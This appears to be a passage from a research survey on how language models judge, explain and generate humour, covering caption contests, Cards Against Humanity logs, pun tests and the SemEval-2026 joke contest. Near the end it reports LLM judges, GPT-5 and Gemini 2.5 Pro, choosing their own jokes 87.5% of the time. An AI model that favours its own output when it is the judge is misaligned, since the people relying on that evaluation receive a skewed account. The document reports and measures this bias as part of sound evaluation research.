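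The first stage gave the models background knowledge by continuing their general training on 4,123 documents, about 6.3 million tokens (words or parts of words). Nearly half of this text was transcripts of a podcast about the caption contest. The rest included other discussions of cartoons, weekly commentaries by the frequent winner Lawrence Wood, parts of books on writing captions, and ordinary web text.

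In the second stage, the models learned from 5,163 written examples of reasoning about 736 cartoons. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted these examples from human descriptions of the cartoons. Each draft followed a fixed order: reconstruct the scene, find what is odd about it, and work out which caption makes sense of the oddity. Automatic checks flagged faulty drafts for people to correct or discard, and GPT-4o rewrote the accepted ones in the style of a caption writer.

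In one example, a cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat and the man next to it gesturing at it in annoyance. The model has to choose among five captions. It rejects "Unfortunately, the co-pay is an arm and a leg" because nothing in the scene is medical, and picks "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." This caption refers to the amoeba's biology and explains that the man is annoyed because the amoeba takes up too much room. The humour comes from applying an airline's rules to a microscopic creature that has become huge.

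The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a numerical reward for each. For every question, the model wrote several answers, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward had four parts:

- 0.4 for choosing the right caption;
- 0.2 for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format;
- up to 0.2 for reasoning based on what is visible in the cartoon;
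- up to 0.2 for good style, judged by guidelines for captionists.

An LLM judge scored the last two parts, which counted only if the model chose the right caption. This rule prevents elegant reasoning from being rewarded when it leads to the wrong caption. In the amoeba example, a correct answer in the proper format scores between 0.6 and 1, while choosing the medical caption scores at most 0.2, however well the model describes the aeroplane.

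The researchers tested the models on matching and ranking pairs from Hessel and colleagues, and on 350 pairs of each rank-based type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including results for the largest Qwen model before and after training.

| | Matching | Finalist against other entry | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 56.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 50.3 |
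| Qwen, after training | 69.3 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 |
| 21 non-experts | 53.0 | 65.6 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| One expert | 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 40.0 |

The training worked best on the pairs with a finalist, where the trained model scored 76.1%, well above the non-experts' 65.6% and o3's 62.9%. Asking smaller Qwen models to reason step by step, without the special training, helped much less. On the other three tests, however, o3 did better than the trained model. On the hardest pairs, the trained model scored 50.9%, about the same as a coin toss and barely above its 50.3% before training.

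The finalist pairs also differ from the rank-based ones in whose taste they reflect. They come from the collection in which editors chose many of the finalists, so a model can do well on them partly by learning the editors' taste, even though the researchers describe the right answer as the caption that the crowd preferred. This may be one reason the gain was 20 points on these pairs but only 9 on the easier rank-based pairs. GPT-4o scored 82.4% on similar pairs after training directly on the crowd's ranking, though it was also given corrected descriptions in place of the images.

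The human results need even more caution. The non-experts were 21 graduate students from the researchers' own group, who answered 15 questions per task without pay. They matched captions to cartoons correctly 53% of the time, while the three people Hessel and colleagues tested were right 94% of the time. A model that beats "non-expert humans" on these cartoons may therefore lose to a different group of non-experts. The students may have scored lower because they were less familiar with American culture, which New Yorker cartoons rely on heavily.

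The single expert, a member of the research team, identified every finalist but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the easier rank-based pairs and 40% of the harder ones. If the expert answered the same 15 questions as the students, these figures mean nine and six correct answers, with a margin of error of about 25 points. The researchers' explanation is that experts value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get. This would fit the gap between editors and readers that Hessel and colleagues found, but one person is thin evidence. Someone who has followed the contest for years may also remember some of the finalists.

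### Explaining a joke and predicting its reception

Explaining captions and ranking them are largely separate skills. Earlier caption tests mixed the two, so a model could fail a ranking question because it missed the joke or because its taste differed from the voters', and it was impossible to tell which from the score. Narad and colleagues therefore designed HumorBench to score only explanations.

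In the Istanbul researchers' tests, o3 chose the crowd's favourite in 69.1% of the easier rank-based pairs and 54.6% of the harder ones, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 87.5% on HumorBench, so it could usually explain a good caption but was only modestly better than chance at predicting how popular one would be. HumorBench also provides a written description of the cartoon, while the ranking test required o3 to look at the image, so some of its ranking errors may come from misreading the picture.

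By contrast, GPT-4o was weaker at explaining jokes but became much better at predicting the vote after fine-tuning. HumorBench includes a hard subset of the 100 facts that models most often missed. One comes from a cartoon in which a shark carrying a person on its back asks another shark for "some help carrying the groceries". A correct explanation has to state that the sharks see the person as groceries, and only four in ten models included this. On this subset, o3 scored 59.9% and ordinary GPT-4o 42.7%. Yet fine-tuning on the voters' preferences, without any explanations, brought GPT-4o to 79.4% on the easier ranking pairs.

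Models have also improved faster at explaining captions than at ranking them. In a 2023 study by Hessel and colleagues, crowd workers preferred human explanations to GPT-4's in 67.7% of pairs. GPT-4 often misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one says they don't care for modern architecture. GPT-4 thought the modern architecture was the hole, but the joke is about the cave. Two years later, o3 could explain most captions, while models without special training had improved only from about 67% to 69% on the easier ranking pairs.

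The facts in HumorBench all come from contest finalists and published cartoons, so a model never has to consider whether a joke works. The explanations in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* have a similar limitation. o1-preview had to explain why each caption was funny, under instructions that called it "the winning caption" even if it ranked around 1000th. GPT-4o then received the explanations for two captions and still had to decide which one the voters would like more.

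Explanations still improved the fine-tuned model by 3 points on the easier pairs and 3.5 on the harder ones. A model that fails to recognise a pun cannot account for its appeal to voters, so a model's understanding of captions probably limits how well it can rank them.

Spangher and colleagues roughly estimated how much of an audience's taste can be put into words. In humour, fiction and academic peer review, written criteria captured 61% to 85% of the preference they could measure, compared with at least 85% in fields such as mathematics and law. Humour was relatively easy to put into words, but simple programs could check few of the criteria. Language models both proposed and applied the criteria, so a professional cartoon editor might have written better ones.

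The untuned models in these caption studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both ranking and explaining captions. Stronger reasoning should reduce errors from misreading a cartoon or missing a reference. It is less likely to help a model rank two captions it already interprets correctly, unless the model also has some information about the voters.

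## Cards Against Humanity: general-purpose models choosing the funniest card

The online version of the party game Cards Against Humanity has recorded hundreds of thousands of rounds, each with a single player's choice, whereas the caption contest collects thousands of votes on one cartoon.

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, a judge draws a prompt card with a question or a gap to fill, such as "TSA guidelines now prohibit ___ on airplanes". The other players each submit an answer card from their hand, for instance "Goblins" or "The right amount of cocaine", and the judge picks the winner. Many cards are deliberately offensive.

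On the game's experimental website, a visitor sees one prompt and ten answer cards and picks the funniest. The visitor has no judge or group to amuse, so the correct answer in each round is the card that person found funniest at that moment.

### Popular cards and rare combinations

*Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) was the first attempt to predict these choices. It used logs of about 300,000 rounds, with 581 prompt cards and 2,128 answer cards but no information about the players. Its programs had to name the card the player had picked, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time.

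The simplest good method ignored the prompt and picked the answer card with the highest win rate in the training rounds. It was right 20.7% of the time. A classifier built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, scored 20.4% whether it was given both cards or only the answer card.

Given only the prompt, the classifier scored 9.9%. It could not do better than chance, because all ten cards in a round share the same prompt. Including the prompt did not improve the classifier, which is better evidence that the prompt added little.

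Short and crude cards tended to win. "The death penalty" and "Joe Biden" each won more than 20% of the rounds they appeared in, while "The significance of eyes in King Lear" won fewer than 2%. Cards with very positive sentiment also did badly.

Players probably pay attention to the prompt. The card "like 50 mosquito bites" won more often than usual when it completed "I'm up all night for". But such matches are hard to learn from the logs, since each answer card appeared 1,149 times on average and each combination of prompt and answer only three or four times. Predictions based on each combination's past win rate were right just 15.6% of the time. The programs of 2022 may also have been too weak to work out why a card suited a prompt.

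New cards have no win rate on which to base a prediction. When Ofer and Shahaf tested the classifier on answer cards that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 14.6%.

### Five language models play the same rounds

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave the task to general-purpose language models. They used newer logs, from November 2023 to April 2025, and left out rounds that players had skipped, finished in under 10 seconds or spent more than two minutes on. From the remaining 107,562 rounds, they drew 4,947 at random.

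The five models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They were told that profanity and political incorrectness were acceptable in this game and that they should choose the funniest card, answering with only its number and text. They received no examples of players' choices. Each model played every round twice, with the ten cards in a different random order each time.

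That made 9,894 records, of which 9,612 had a valid answer from every model. Gemini caused nearly all the losses by failing to choose a card 280 times, probably because its content filters reacted to the prompts.

For comparison, the team built two predictors from 84,110 other rounds. One picked the card with the highest win rate, and the other applied decision trees to information about the prompt, the answer card and its subject.

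| Method | Matched the player's choice |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| Five language models | 13–18% |
| Most popular card | 19.1% |
| Trained decision trees | 19.8% |

Claude scored highest of the five models, followed by Grok and Gemini, then DeepSeek and GPT. All five beat chance, but none did as well as simply picking the most popular card.

This comparison favours the two predictors, because they were trained on tens of thousands of players' choices and the language models were not. The 2022 classifier's result on unfamiliar cards is a closer comparison. It scored 14.6%, which is within the language models' range, although on different rounds.

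The task also differed slightly from predicting which card a player would choose, because the instructions asked each model which card was funniest. When a prompt had two gaps, the model filled only one, so it could not judge how the two answers worked together.

The models agreed with one another much more often than with the players. Two models chose the same card in 21.4% to 44.9% of rounds, depending on the pair. When a model attempted the same round twice, it repeated its choice between 49.5% (GPT) and 63.3% (Grok) of the time. Fettach and colleagues suggest that the models have partly converged on a shared sense of humour that differs from people's.

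### Position bias and topic bias

A card's position in the list explains part of what looks like a model's taste. The team shuffled the cards, so a model without a position bias would choose each of the ten positions about equally often, but none of the five models did. DeepSeek had the strongest bias and favoured the third card, Grok favoured the last, and Claude mildly favoured the early ones. GPT and Gemini had weaker biases, but still far larger than chance would produce.

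Players may also favour cards in certain positions. When Ofer and Shahaf gave their classifier the order of the cards on the screen, its accuracy rose slightly, to 21.1%, and cards in the centre seemed to have an advantage. The newer logs do not include the order.

Fettach and colleagues write that position and topic together explain a substantial share of the agreement between models. But position can hardly have raised that agreement, because the team compared one model's choice in the first shuffle with the other model's choice in the second. Two models that always chose the card in third position would usually pick different cards. Position bias therefore probably makes the models look less alike than they are, and it also lowers their agreement with the players.

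Topic bias is a more plausible explanation for the agreement. The team used another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to sort each answer card into one or more of 15 topics, then compared the cards that players and models chose.

| Topic of the chosen card | Players | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily and gross-out humour | 21% | 31–40% | 24% |
| Sex | 24% | 29–38% | 15% |
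| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity and demographics | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

Safety training is one possible explanation. Models trained not to offend people may avoid jokes about politics or ethnic groups even when told that such jokes are acceptable. But this explanation fits the sexual cards less well, because four of the five models chose them more often than the players did, and only GPT avoided them.

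The models may have judged the players correctly even though they chose crude cards more often than the players did. If crude cards win slightly more often than other cards, a model will match the most players by picking a crude card in nearly every round that offers one, even though the players themselves choose many other cards.

To measure how much these two biases influence the models, the team tried to predict each model's choices from the positions and topics of the cards, without the prompt. These predictions were right in 36.1% of rounds for Grok, 35.1% for DeepSeek, 33.9% for Gemini, 24.4% for Claude and 17.1% for GPT. Position and topic clearly account for a good deal of the first three models' choices but much less of GPT's, so GPT's low match with the players must have other causes.

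The exact size of the biases may depend on how the question was worded. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer and Kumar, 2026) found that models have strong, repeatable preferences among answers when none is clearly best, but that seemingly unimportant changes to the question can alter those preferences a great deal. The card study used one wording for prompts with one gap and nearly the same wording for prompts with two.

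### Do the models have a poor sense of humour?

The logs contain only one player's choice per round, so nobody knows how often two people would choose the same card from the same ten. Without that rate, we can't tell whether a score of 13–18% means the models have a poor sense of humour.

An invented round illustrates why this matters. Suppose that 30% of players would choose one particular card and that the rest would spread evenly over the other nine, at about 7.8% each. The best possible prediction is the favourite card, and it is right only 30% of the time. The chance that two players agree is lower still:

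0.30² + 9 × 0.078² ≈ 0.14

A model with the taste of a typical player would therefore score 14% in this round, no better than many of the scores above. Two models that both picked the crowd's favourite would always agree with each other, but they would agree with a random player only 30% of the time. Models can therefore agree with one another more than with people simply because they are good at predicting the most popular card.

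The real logs put a lower limit of about 11% on how often two players would agree. Picking the most popular card matches 19.1% of players, and agreement is lowest if the remaining choices are spread evenly over the other nine cards (0.191² + 9 × 0.09² ≈ 0.11). The logs don't set a useful upper limit. The models match a player better than another player would if the true figure is 12%, but far worse if it is 40%.

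A simple table of win rates does better than the models, so they do not fully capture these players' average taste. A model often changes its answer when the cards are shuffled, which is further evidence of this.

Other studies have measured agreement between people on similar tasks. The cartoon experts in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* agreed clearly more often than chance. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people judged pairs of jokes about news headlines, and their agreement was 31.7%. If that figure is the share of pairs on which all three gave the same answer, it is not far above the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

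*HumorRank* (2026) compared a Llama model with people more directly, on 90 pairs of jokes. The model's agreement with two human raters did not differ significantly from the agreement between people, but with so few pairs and raters, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

The clearest measurement of both kinds of agreement comes from outside humour. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied which sentences people highlight in web documents. Both work for Glasp, whose highlighting platform supplied 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 documents. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences in these documents by importance.

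Agreement here is the share of chosen sentences that two parties had in common, minus the share expected from the sentences' position and length. Two readers scored 0.040 with each other, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 with each other, about five times as much. The best model scored 0.047 with readers, so it matched a reader about as well as another reader did. The typical model scored about half as much with readers as a second reader did.

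A model can therefore match one person poorly and still do as well as other people do, even when models agree closely with each other. It is uncertain whether this is also true of joke cards. The readers had no instructions while the models did, and a stricter comparison roughly halved the gap between the two kinds of agreement.

Showing the same ten cards to many players would settle the question. It would also show which rounds have a clear favourite, which the card logs do not. This probably matters, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings of open-ended answers followed human ratings much less closely where people disagreed.

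### Which players the models matched

A low average could also mean that a model matches one group of players well and another badly. Visitors to the website can fill in a survey about their gender, sexual orientation, race, political views, country and US state. Fettach and colleagues used the answers to compare how often the models matched different groups, and found no substantial differences.

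The test was weak, as they acknowledge. Half the rounds had no player identifier, and the other half came from 824 players, who averaged about three rounds each. A group of 100 players would therefore supply about 300 rounds. If a model matched 16% of their choices, the margin of error would be about four points either way, nearly as wide as the range from the worst model to the best. Smaller groups would have wider margins.

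The check also does not compare the players' tastes. Men and women could prefer quite different cards even if a model matched 16% of each group's choices. The survey did not ask about age. A collection such as HaHackathon, in which many people rated the same texts, is much better for finding differences by gender and age.

The players are also unrepresentative of the public. They are mostly Western and chose to visit the website of a game known for offensive jokes. A model that matched their choices perfectly could still be bad at predicting what other people find funny.

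### Learning which cards a judge likes

The five models knew nothing about the player whose choice they had to match, whereas people playing the party game usually know the judge and choose a card accordingly. Winter and Lakhany studied play with a known judge, using models as both player and judge, and found that Claude predicted GPT-4o's choices much better after seeing 97 earlier ones.

Their cards came from the family edition, which made refusals less likely. They used 11 prompt cards and 32 answer cards, which gave 5,456 combinations of a prompt and two answers. Position affected the choices in this experiment too, with GPT-4o favouring the second of the two answers and Claude the first. Fewer than 5% of the combinations met the study's condition that the two models consistently disagree.

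Claude could simply have learned which cards GPT-4o tended to choose, because there were only 32 answer cards and each appeared about six times on average in the 97 examples. The table of win rates that worked so well on human players used the same method, but for a crowd instead of one judge. A test with new answer cards would show whether Claude had learned anything more general.

Adding GPT-4o's reasons for its choices corrected 24 of Claude's predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong. This suggests the reasons contained some useful information beyond the list of winning cards. GPT-4o wrote its reasons while making its choices, but the website's players gave none, so it is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to predicting people's choices. Fine-tuning on readers' votes did help with New Yorker captions, however.

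### Puns without a double meaning

The topic bias may mean that models respond to how a joke looks rather than how it works. The card game cannot separate the two, because a crude card may also be the funniest. Replacing a word in a pun to remove its double meaning gives a better test, because the result still looks like a joke.

In the study by Zangari, Marcuzzo and their colleagues at Cardiff University and Ca' Foscari University of Venice, ruined puns misled GPT-4o most often when a nonsense phrase sounded like the original word. GPT-4o may have restored the original pun and judged that instead.

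The team also tested whether typical joke phrases alone could mislead the models. They took six patterns, including "Old ... never die, they just ...", and collected 100 puns and 100 ordinary sentences for each. One pun was "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and its ordinary counterpart ended with "became chaotic". Precision, the share of texts called puns that really were puns, was 15 to 21 points lower than on an older pun collection, depending on the model.

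Five native English speakers examined 80 incorrect answers from each of three models. Of GPT-4o's 80 answers, 66 relied on a meaning that the sentence did not support, and 50 paired two words that did not sound or look similar enough for a pun. An answer could contain both errors. Only nine of GPT-4o's answers gave a word a meaning it does not have.

In Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), co-author Jose Camacho-Collados calls the models' understanding of puns "just an illusion" and says they insist that a sentence is funny when it only looks like a pun. The second claim goes beyond the experiment, which tested whether models could tell if a text contained a pun, not whether it was funny. The paper notes that some of the nonsense sentences may be amusing because they are absurd.

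Newer models still make the same mistake, but much less often when they have to explain their answers. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 445 puns that combine a picture with a caption, and on 890 altered versions that were no longer puns. In one pun, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". Replacing the pears with apples, in both the picture and the caption, removes the play on "pair".

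For puns based on sound, the models correctly rejected the following shares of altered versions:

| | Yes-or-no question | Asked to explain the pun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.8% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.4% | 35.3% |

Having to name the two words and their meanings made it harder to accept a sentence just because it looked like a pun. It also reduced the share of real puns that GPT-5.1 recognised from 93.3% to 79.4%.

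The yes-or-no results therefore underestimate what the models can work out about a pun. The card game may also underestimate them, since they had to name a card without explaining how it fitted the prompt. Explaining their choice might make the models less influenced by a card's position or topic. It would help less in predicting the choice of a player who picked the crude card without thinking much about the prompt.

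## SemEval-2026: choosing among generated jokes for a human audience

In the caption contest and the card game, people write the jokes and a model only has to predict which ones other people will like. A program that writes jokes has to make the same prediction about its own, because it can produce dozens on one subject but usually has to choose one.

SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, set this problem as Task 1 for 2026 under the name MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate). *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first shared contest in general-purpose humour generation. Castro and Chiruzzo had also collected the Spanish tweets that people barely agreed were funny or not. This time, voters chose the funnier of two jokes instead of giving scores.

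### The contest and its voters

Each joke had to relate to a given news headline or contain two given words that rarely occur together. According to the contest page, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), these constraints were meant to stop programs from retrieving jokes from the web. The organisers supplied the headlines and words but no examples of good or bad jokes. Programs could compete in English, Spanish and Chinese, and a separate task was to write captions for short animated images.

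The final test had 300 items per language. Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, counted 275 with only a headline, 24 with a headline and two words, and one with only two words. The English words for that last item were "hammer" and "laptop". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about someone who taps a frozen laptop with a hammer: "Now it runs perfectly and flinches every time I walk into the room."

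According to MWAHAHA's results page, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid raters from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The ranking combines the votes of both groups. Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, told the teams that they could not vote and that voting would run until 21 February.

The organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reported each system's strength on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a system with a 40-point lead over another wins about 56% of comparisons between them. Systems share a rank when the votes are too few or too evenly split to separate them.

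Thirty-seven teams entered the evaluation. The organisers' baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. The table gives the results for the three languages, including two entries discussed below.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems ranked | 33 | 16 | 21 |
| Systems sharing first place | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Baseline's rating | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
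| Best rating by a team | 1080 | 1182 | 1120 |
| Šuppa and colleagues | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| Tikhonov and Ivanov | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |

The nine English systems tied for first place had ratings within 47 points of each other, so the highest-rated would beat the lowest-rated about 57% of the time. We cannot tell from these ratings how much the voters agreed, because strong but opposite preferences would also produce close ratings. All the entries came from programs, so the contest did not test whether people would have written funnier jokes.

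No English entry was rated above the baseline in the final, although at least one had been in a trial round in late 2025. That entry scored 1282 against the baseline's 1096, which corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four, according to the organisers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025). But the organisers counted only each participant's best-rated submission in the trial, which favours participants who submit several times and get lucky once.

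### From 25 jokes to 50 candidates

In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, and over 90% were repeats of the same 25. With so few distinct jokes to choose from, a better judge of humour would not have helped much.

Newer models still vary in originality, which researchers can now study as a matter of degree. Amir, Ngo and colleagues compared 480 jokes, 400 by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 and 80 from another collection, with a million jokes from Reddit. The less a joke's text resembled those on Reddit, the more original three professional comedians tended to find it, with a correlation of 0.37. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*.

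Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that the main difficulty has moved from writing jokes to choosing among them. Their system wrote 50 candidates for each item. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 listed associations with the given headline or words, expanded and refined the list, and then combined associations into jokes. The sampling method encouraged less probable answers. Simple checks removed jokes that broke the rules, and when several candidates were nearly the same, the system kept the most typical one.

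The remaining candidates all met the constraints, and current models can make almost any of them sound like a joke. Choosing the best one therefore depends on fairly small differences and on the taste of an unfamiliar audience.

### Seventeen features and a preference model

Tikhonov and Ivanov trained their system on pairs of jokes for which people had already chosen a winner. A language model first wrote seven to ten short descriptions of how the jokes in each pair differed, several thousand in all. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions and dropped the rare ones, and a language model merged groups that meant the same thing.

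This left 17 features. Some concern craft, such as a clear punchline, economy of words and avoiding clichés. Others describe kinds of humour, such as wordplay, exaggeration, self-deprecation and dark humour.

A language model then compares two jokes on each feature, giving a number from 0 (the second joke fits better) to 1 (the first fits better). In one of the paper's examples, the first joke is about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets the order, and the second is about a friend with an "irrational" fear of pi. The model favours the first joke on natural dialogue (1.0) and subverting expectations (0.95). It favours the second on wordplay (0.0) and economy of words (0.05), and rates them equal on having a clear punchline (0.5).

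The preference model is a regression that learns how much each feature matters to an audience. It multiplies each of the 17 comparisons by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the winner from the total. The first round of training drops features that add little, and the second sets the weights of the rest. If an audience usually prefers the shorter joke, economy of words gets a large weight.

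Fifty candidates form 1,225 possible pairs, and the system compares only some of them. It starts with random pairs, then prioritizes pairs that link separate groups or contain very different jokes. A Bradley–Terry or Elo procedure turns the predicted winners into one ranking, and the system submits the top joke.

The feature scores can be strange. In another example, a language model gave a pun about paying for air in car tyres ("Its called inflation") full marks for character-driven humour, although the joke has no characters, and zero for subverting expectations. A feature's weight can still be useful if such errors are consistent, but the feature may not measure what its label suggests.

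### Did choosing help in the contest?

The system ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. In English, however, it shared first place with eight others, and its rating was 40 points below the baseline's. In Chinese, where it was also in a tie, its rating was 28 points above the baseline's.

Šuppa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plan a joke using four examples from a collection of 98, write 12 versions, criticise them and judge the results against a list of criteria. The instructions were in English for all three languages, but the system did best in Spanish, where it had the highest rating of all. In *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026) produced up to 50 candidates in 15 styles and chose among them by combining an automatic ranking with a person's judgement. They ranked second in Chinese.

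None of these systems clearly beat a baseline that wrote each joke in one step. Perhaps their methods of choosing did not match the voters' taste, or the candidates were so close in quality that even a good choice gained little. Testing a version of Tikhonov and Ivanov's system that picked one of the 50 jokes at random would have helped distinguish these explanations, but they report no such test.

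They had also planned to train on the contest audience's votes from the trial round, but the contest's procedures did not allow it, so they used votes from Humor Arena, their own website, where visitors compare one-liners written by language models. They used the same 17 features for Spanish and Chinese.

### A model that learned one audience's taste

Three datasets that Tikhonov and Ivanov used for training and testing show how much the wrong audience can matter. The first takes its preferences from Reddit votes. For the second, raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, judged a mixture of human and generated jokes. The third has 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, where visitors could also answer that both jokes were good or both were bad. Tikhonov and Ivanov excluded those answers, so the accuracies on Humor Arena cover only pairs with a clear winner.

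Each row in the table is a preference model trained on one dataset, and each column gives the percentage of choices it predicted correctly on that dataset or another. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model predicted Reddit's votes more accurately than any other model predicted any audience's choices, but its accuracy on the other two audiences was close to chance. Testing it only on Reddit would not reveal this. The other two models were less accurate on their own audiences but predicted other audiences' choices correctly 61% to 72% of the time.

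The columns are easier to interpret than the rows, because all three models in a column were tested on the same pairs. In each column, the model trained on that audience did best. On Scale AI's pairs, the Scale AI model had only a small lead, with 64% against 61% for the Humor Arena model. The Scale AI model did better on Reddit's pairs than on its own, probably because Reddit's pairs were easier, not because Scale AI's raters had more in common with Reddit's voters than with each other.

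Tikhonov and Ivanov acknowledge that Reddit votes also depend on factors other than humour, since a joke gets more votes if it appears at a busy time or reaches the top of the page early. Their model may have learned some features of successful Reddit posts that matter little elsewhere. However, clear punchlines and subverted expectations helped to predict preferences in all three datasets.

The audiences judged different jokes, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf, also in the workshop proceedings, found a similar asymmetry in the simpler task of detecting humour when they trained models on some types of humour and tested them on others. Dad jokes were the best training material for recognising other types, but the hardest type to recognise after training on the others.

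Comparing jokes in pairs seems to have helped the predictors transfer to unfamiliar datasets. Predictors that used comparisons averaged about 61% on those datasets, against 51% when Tikhonov and Ivanov had a language model score each joke separately on the 17 features. The 61% figure is a reasonable guess at how well their system would do with a new English-speaking audience. There is even less evidence about how well it would do with Chinese voters.

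### Why a plain LLM judge scored below chance

Tikhonov and Ivanov also tried showing a language model two jokes and asking which was better, without giving it a list of features. Its answers matched people's choices in 41% of pairs on Reddit, 32% on Scale AI and 37% on Humor Arena.

All three figures are below chance, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the judge always picked one of the two jokes, its preferences would have to be systematically opposed to people's. Reversing its answers would then give 59%, 68% and 63%. On the Scale AI pairs, this would beat the trained preference model, which scored 64%. Such opposed preferences seem unlikely, since untrained models did better than chance on New Yorker captions and on the joke cards.

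A more ordinary explanation is that the judge sometimes returned a tie or no usable answer, and that these cases counted as errors. If this happened in 36% of cases and the judge chose at random in the rest, it would score 32%, half of the remaining 64%. The other two scores would need failure rates of 18% and 26%. Such rates are quite possible, since an early version of the judging instructions in *HumorRank* produced ties in about 62% of comparisons.

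A tendency to choose the first joke could also explain the scores, but only if the joke people preferred usually came second. If the order were random, this tendency would produce a score of about 50%.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence that language models prefer unfunny jokes. They also make the trained model look better than it should. On Humor Arena, the trained model scores 77%, which is 40 points above the plain judge but only 27 points above guessing.

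### Judges that agree with each other

Researchers use LLM judges because collecting human votes is slow and expensive. Edward Ajayi and Prasenjit Mitra, who wrote both *HumorRank* and *HumorGen*, compared nine joke-writing models this way, using the English test items from MWAHAHA and 400 prompts of their own. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, each decided 25,200 comparisons.

The two judges ranked the nine models almost identically. Their Kendall correlation was 0.889, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so they agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of models. On individual comparisons, they agreed 82.9% of the time.

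The two judges would agree just as much if they shared a taste that people did not. Ajayi and Mitra had also tried other judges and rejected several for being inconsistent or for favouring their own jokes, so the two that remained were more likely than average to agree.

The rejected methods show how easily a judge's biases can determine the result. When Llama scored jokes on four qualities, 88.5% of the total scores were exactly 70 out of 100, and on nearly a third of headlines every joke got the same score. In direct comparisons, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke 87.5% of the time. For Gemini this looks like bias towards its own jokes, because they won only 62.6% of comparisons when Llama was the judge. GPT-5's jokes won 84% under Llama, so GPT-5 may have chosen them largely on merit, or at least by a standard widely shared among models. Both results come from only five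 headlines.

### Do the judges agree with people?

Ajayi and Mitra also asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 to 0.45 between pairs of people and 0.43 to 0.46 between Llama and one person. These moderate values overstate agreement beyond chance because they were calculated from the names of the winning models. With nine names, the formula treats chance agreement as rare, even though each pair of jokes has only two possible winners.

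Two people tossing coins would disagree on half the pairs. If the labels were spread evenly over nine names, the formula would expect disagreement on 89% of them:

alpha = 1 − 0.50 / 0.89 ≈ 0.44

The result would be somewhat lower if a few models won most of the pairs. The reported values are therefore about what coin tossing would produce, and they do not show that Llama agreed with people or that the people agreed with each other.

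In *HumorGen*, three people judged 60 pairs of good jokes, and Llama's choice matched their consensus on 35 pairs (58.3%). If Llama had to choose one joke from each pair, random guessing would do at least this well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra call the result well above chance.

The three people's agreement rate of 31.7% corresponds to 19 of the 60 pairs. If all three chose the same joke on those pairs, a judge that always sided with the majority would match all three votes on 19 pairs and two of three on the other 41, for a total of 139 of 180 votes, or 77%. No judge could score higher than that because people disagreed, but Llama was still far below it, matching 52.4% of individual votes.

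*Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, by Agrawal and Mamidi in the workshop proceedings, compares jokes written by five Qwen3 models on 50 themes. An automated judge ranked the models in exact order of size, while human raters found no significant overall difference. The raters did prefer the largest model on the themes where they agreed with one another, so size may have had some effect. But a joke's length and position also strongly influenced the judge, far more than they influenced people.

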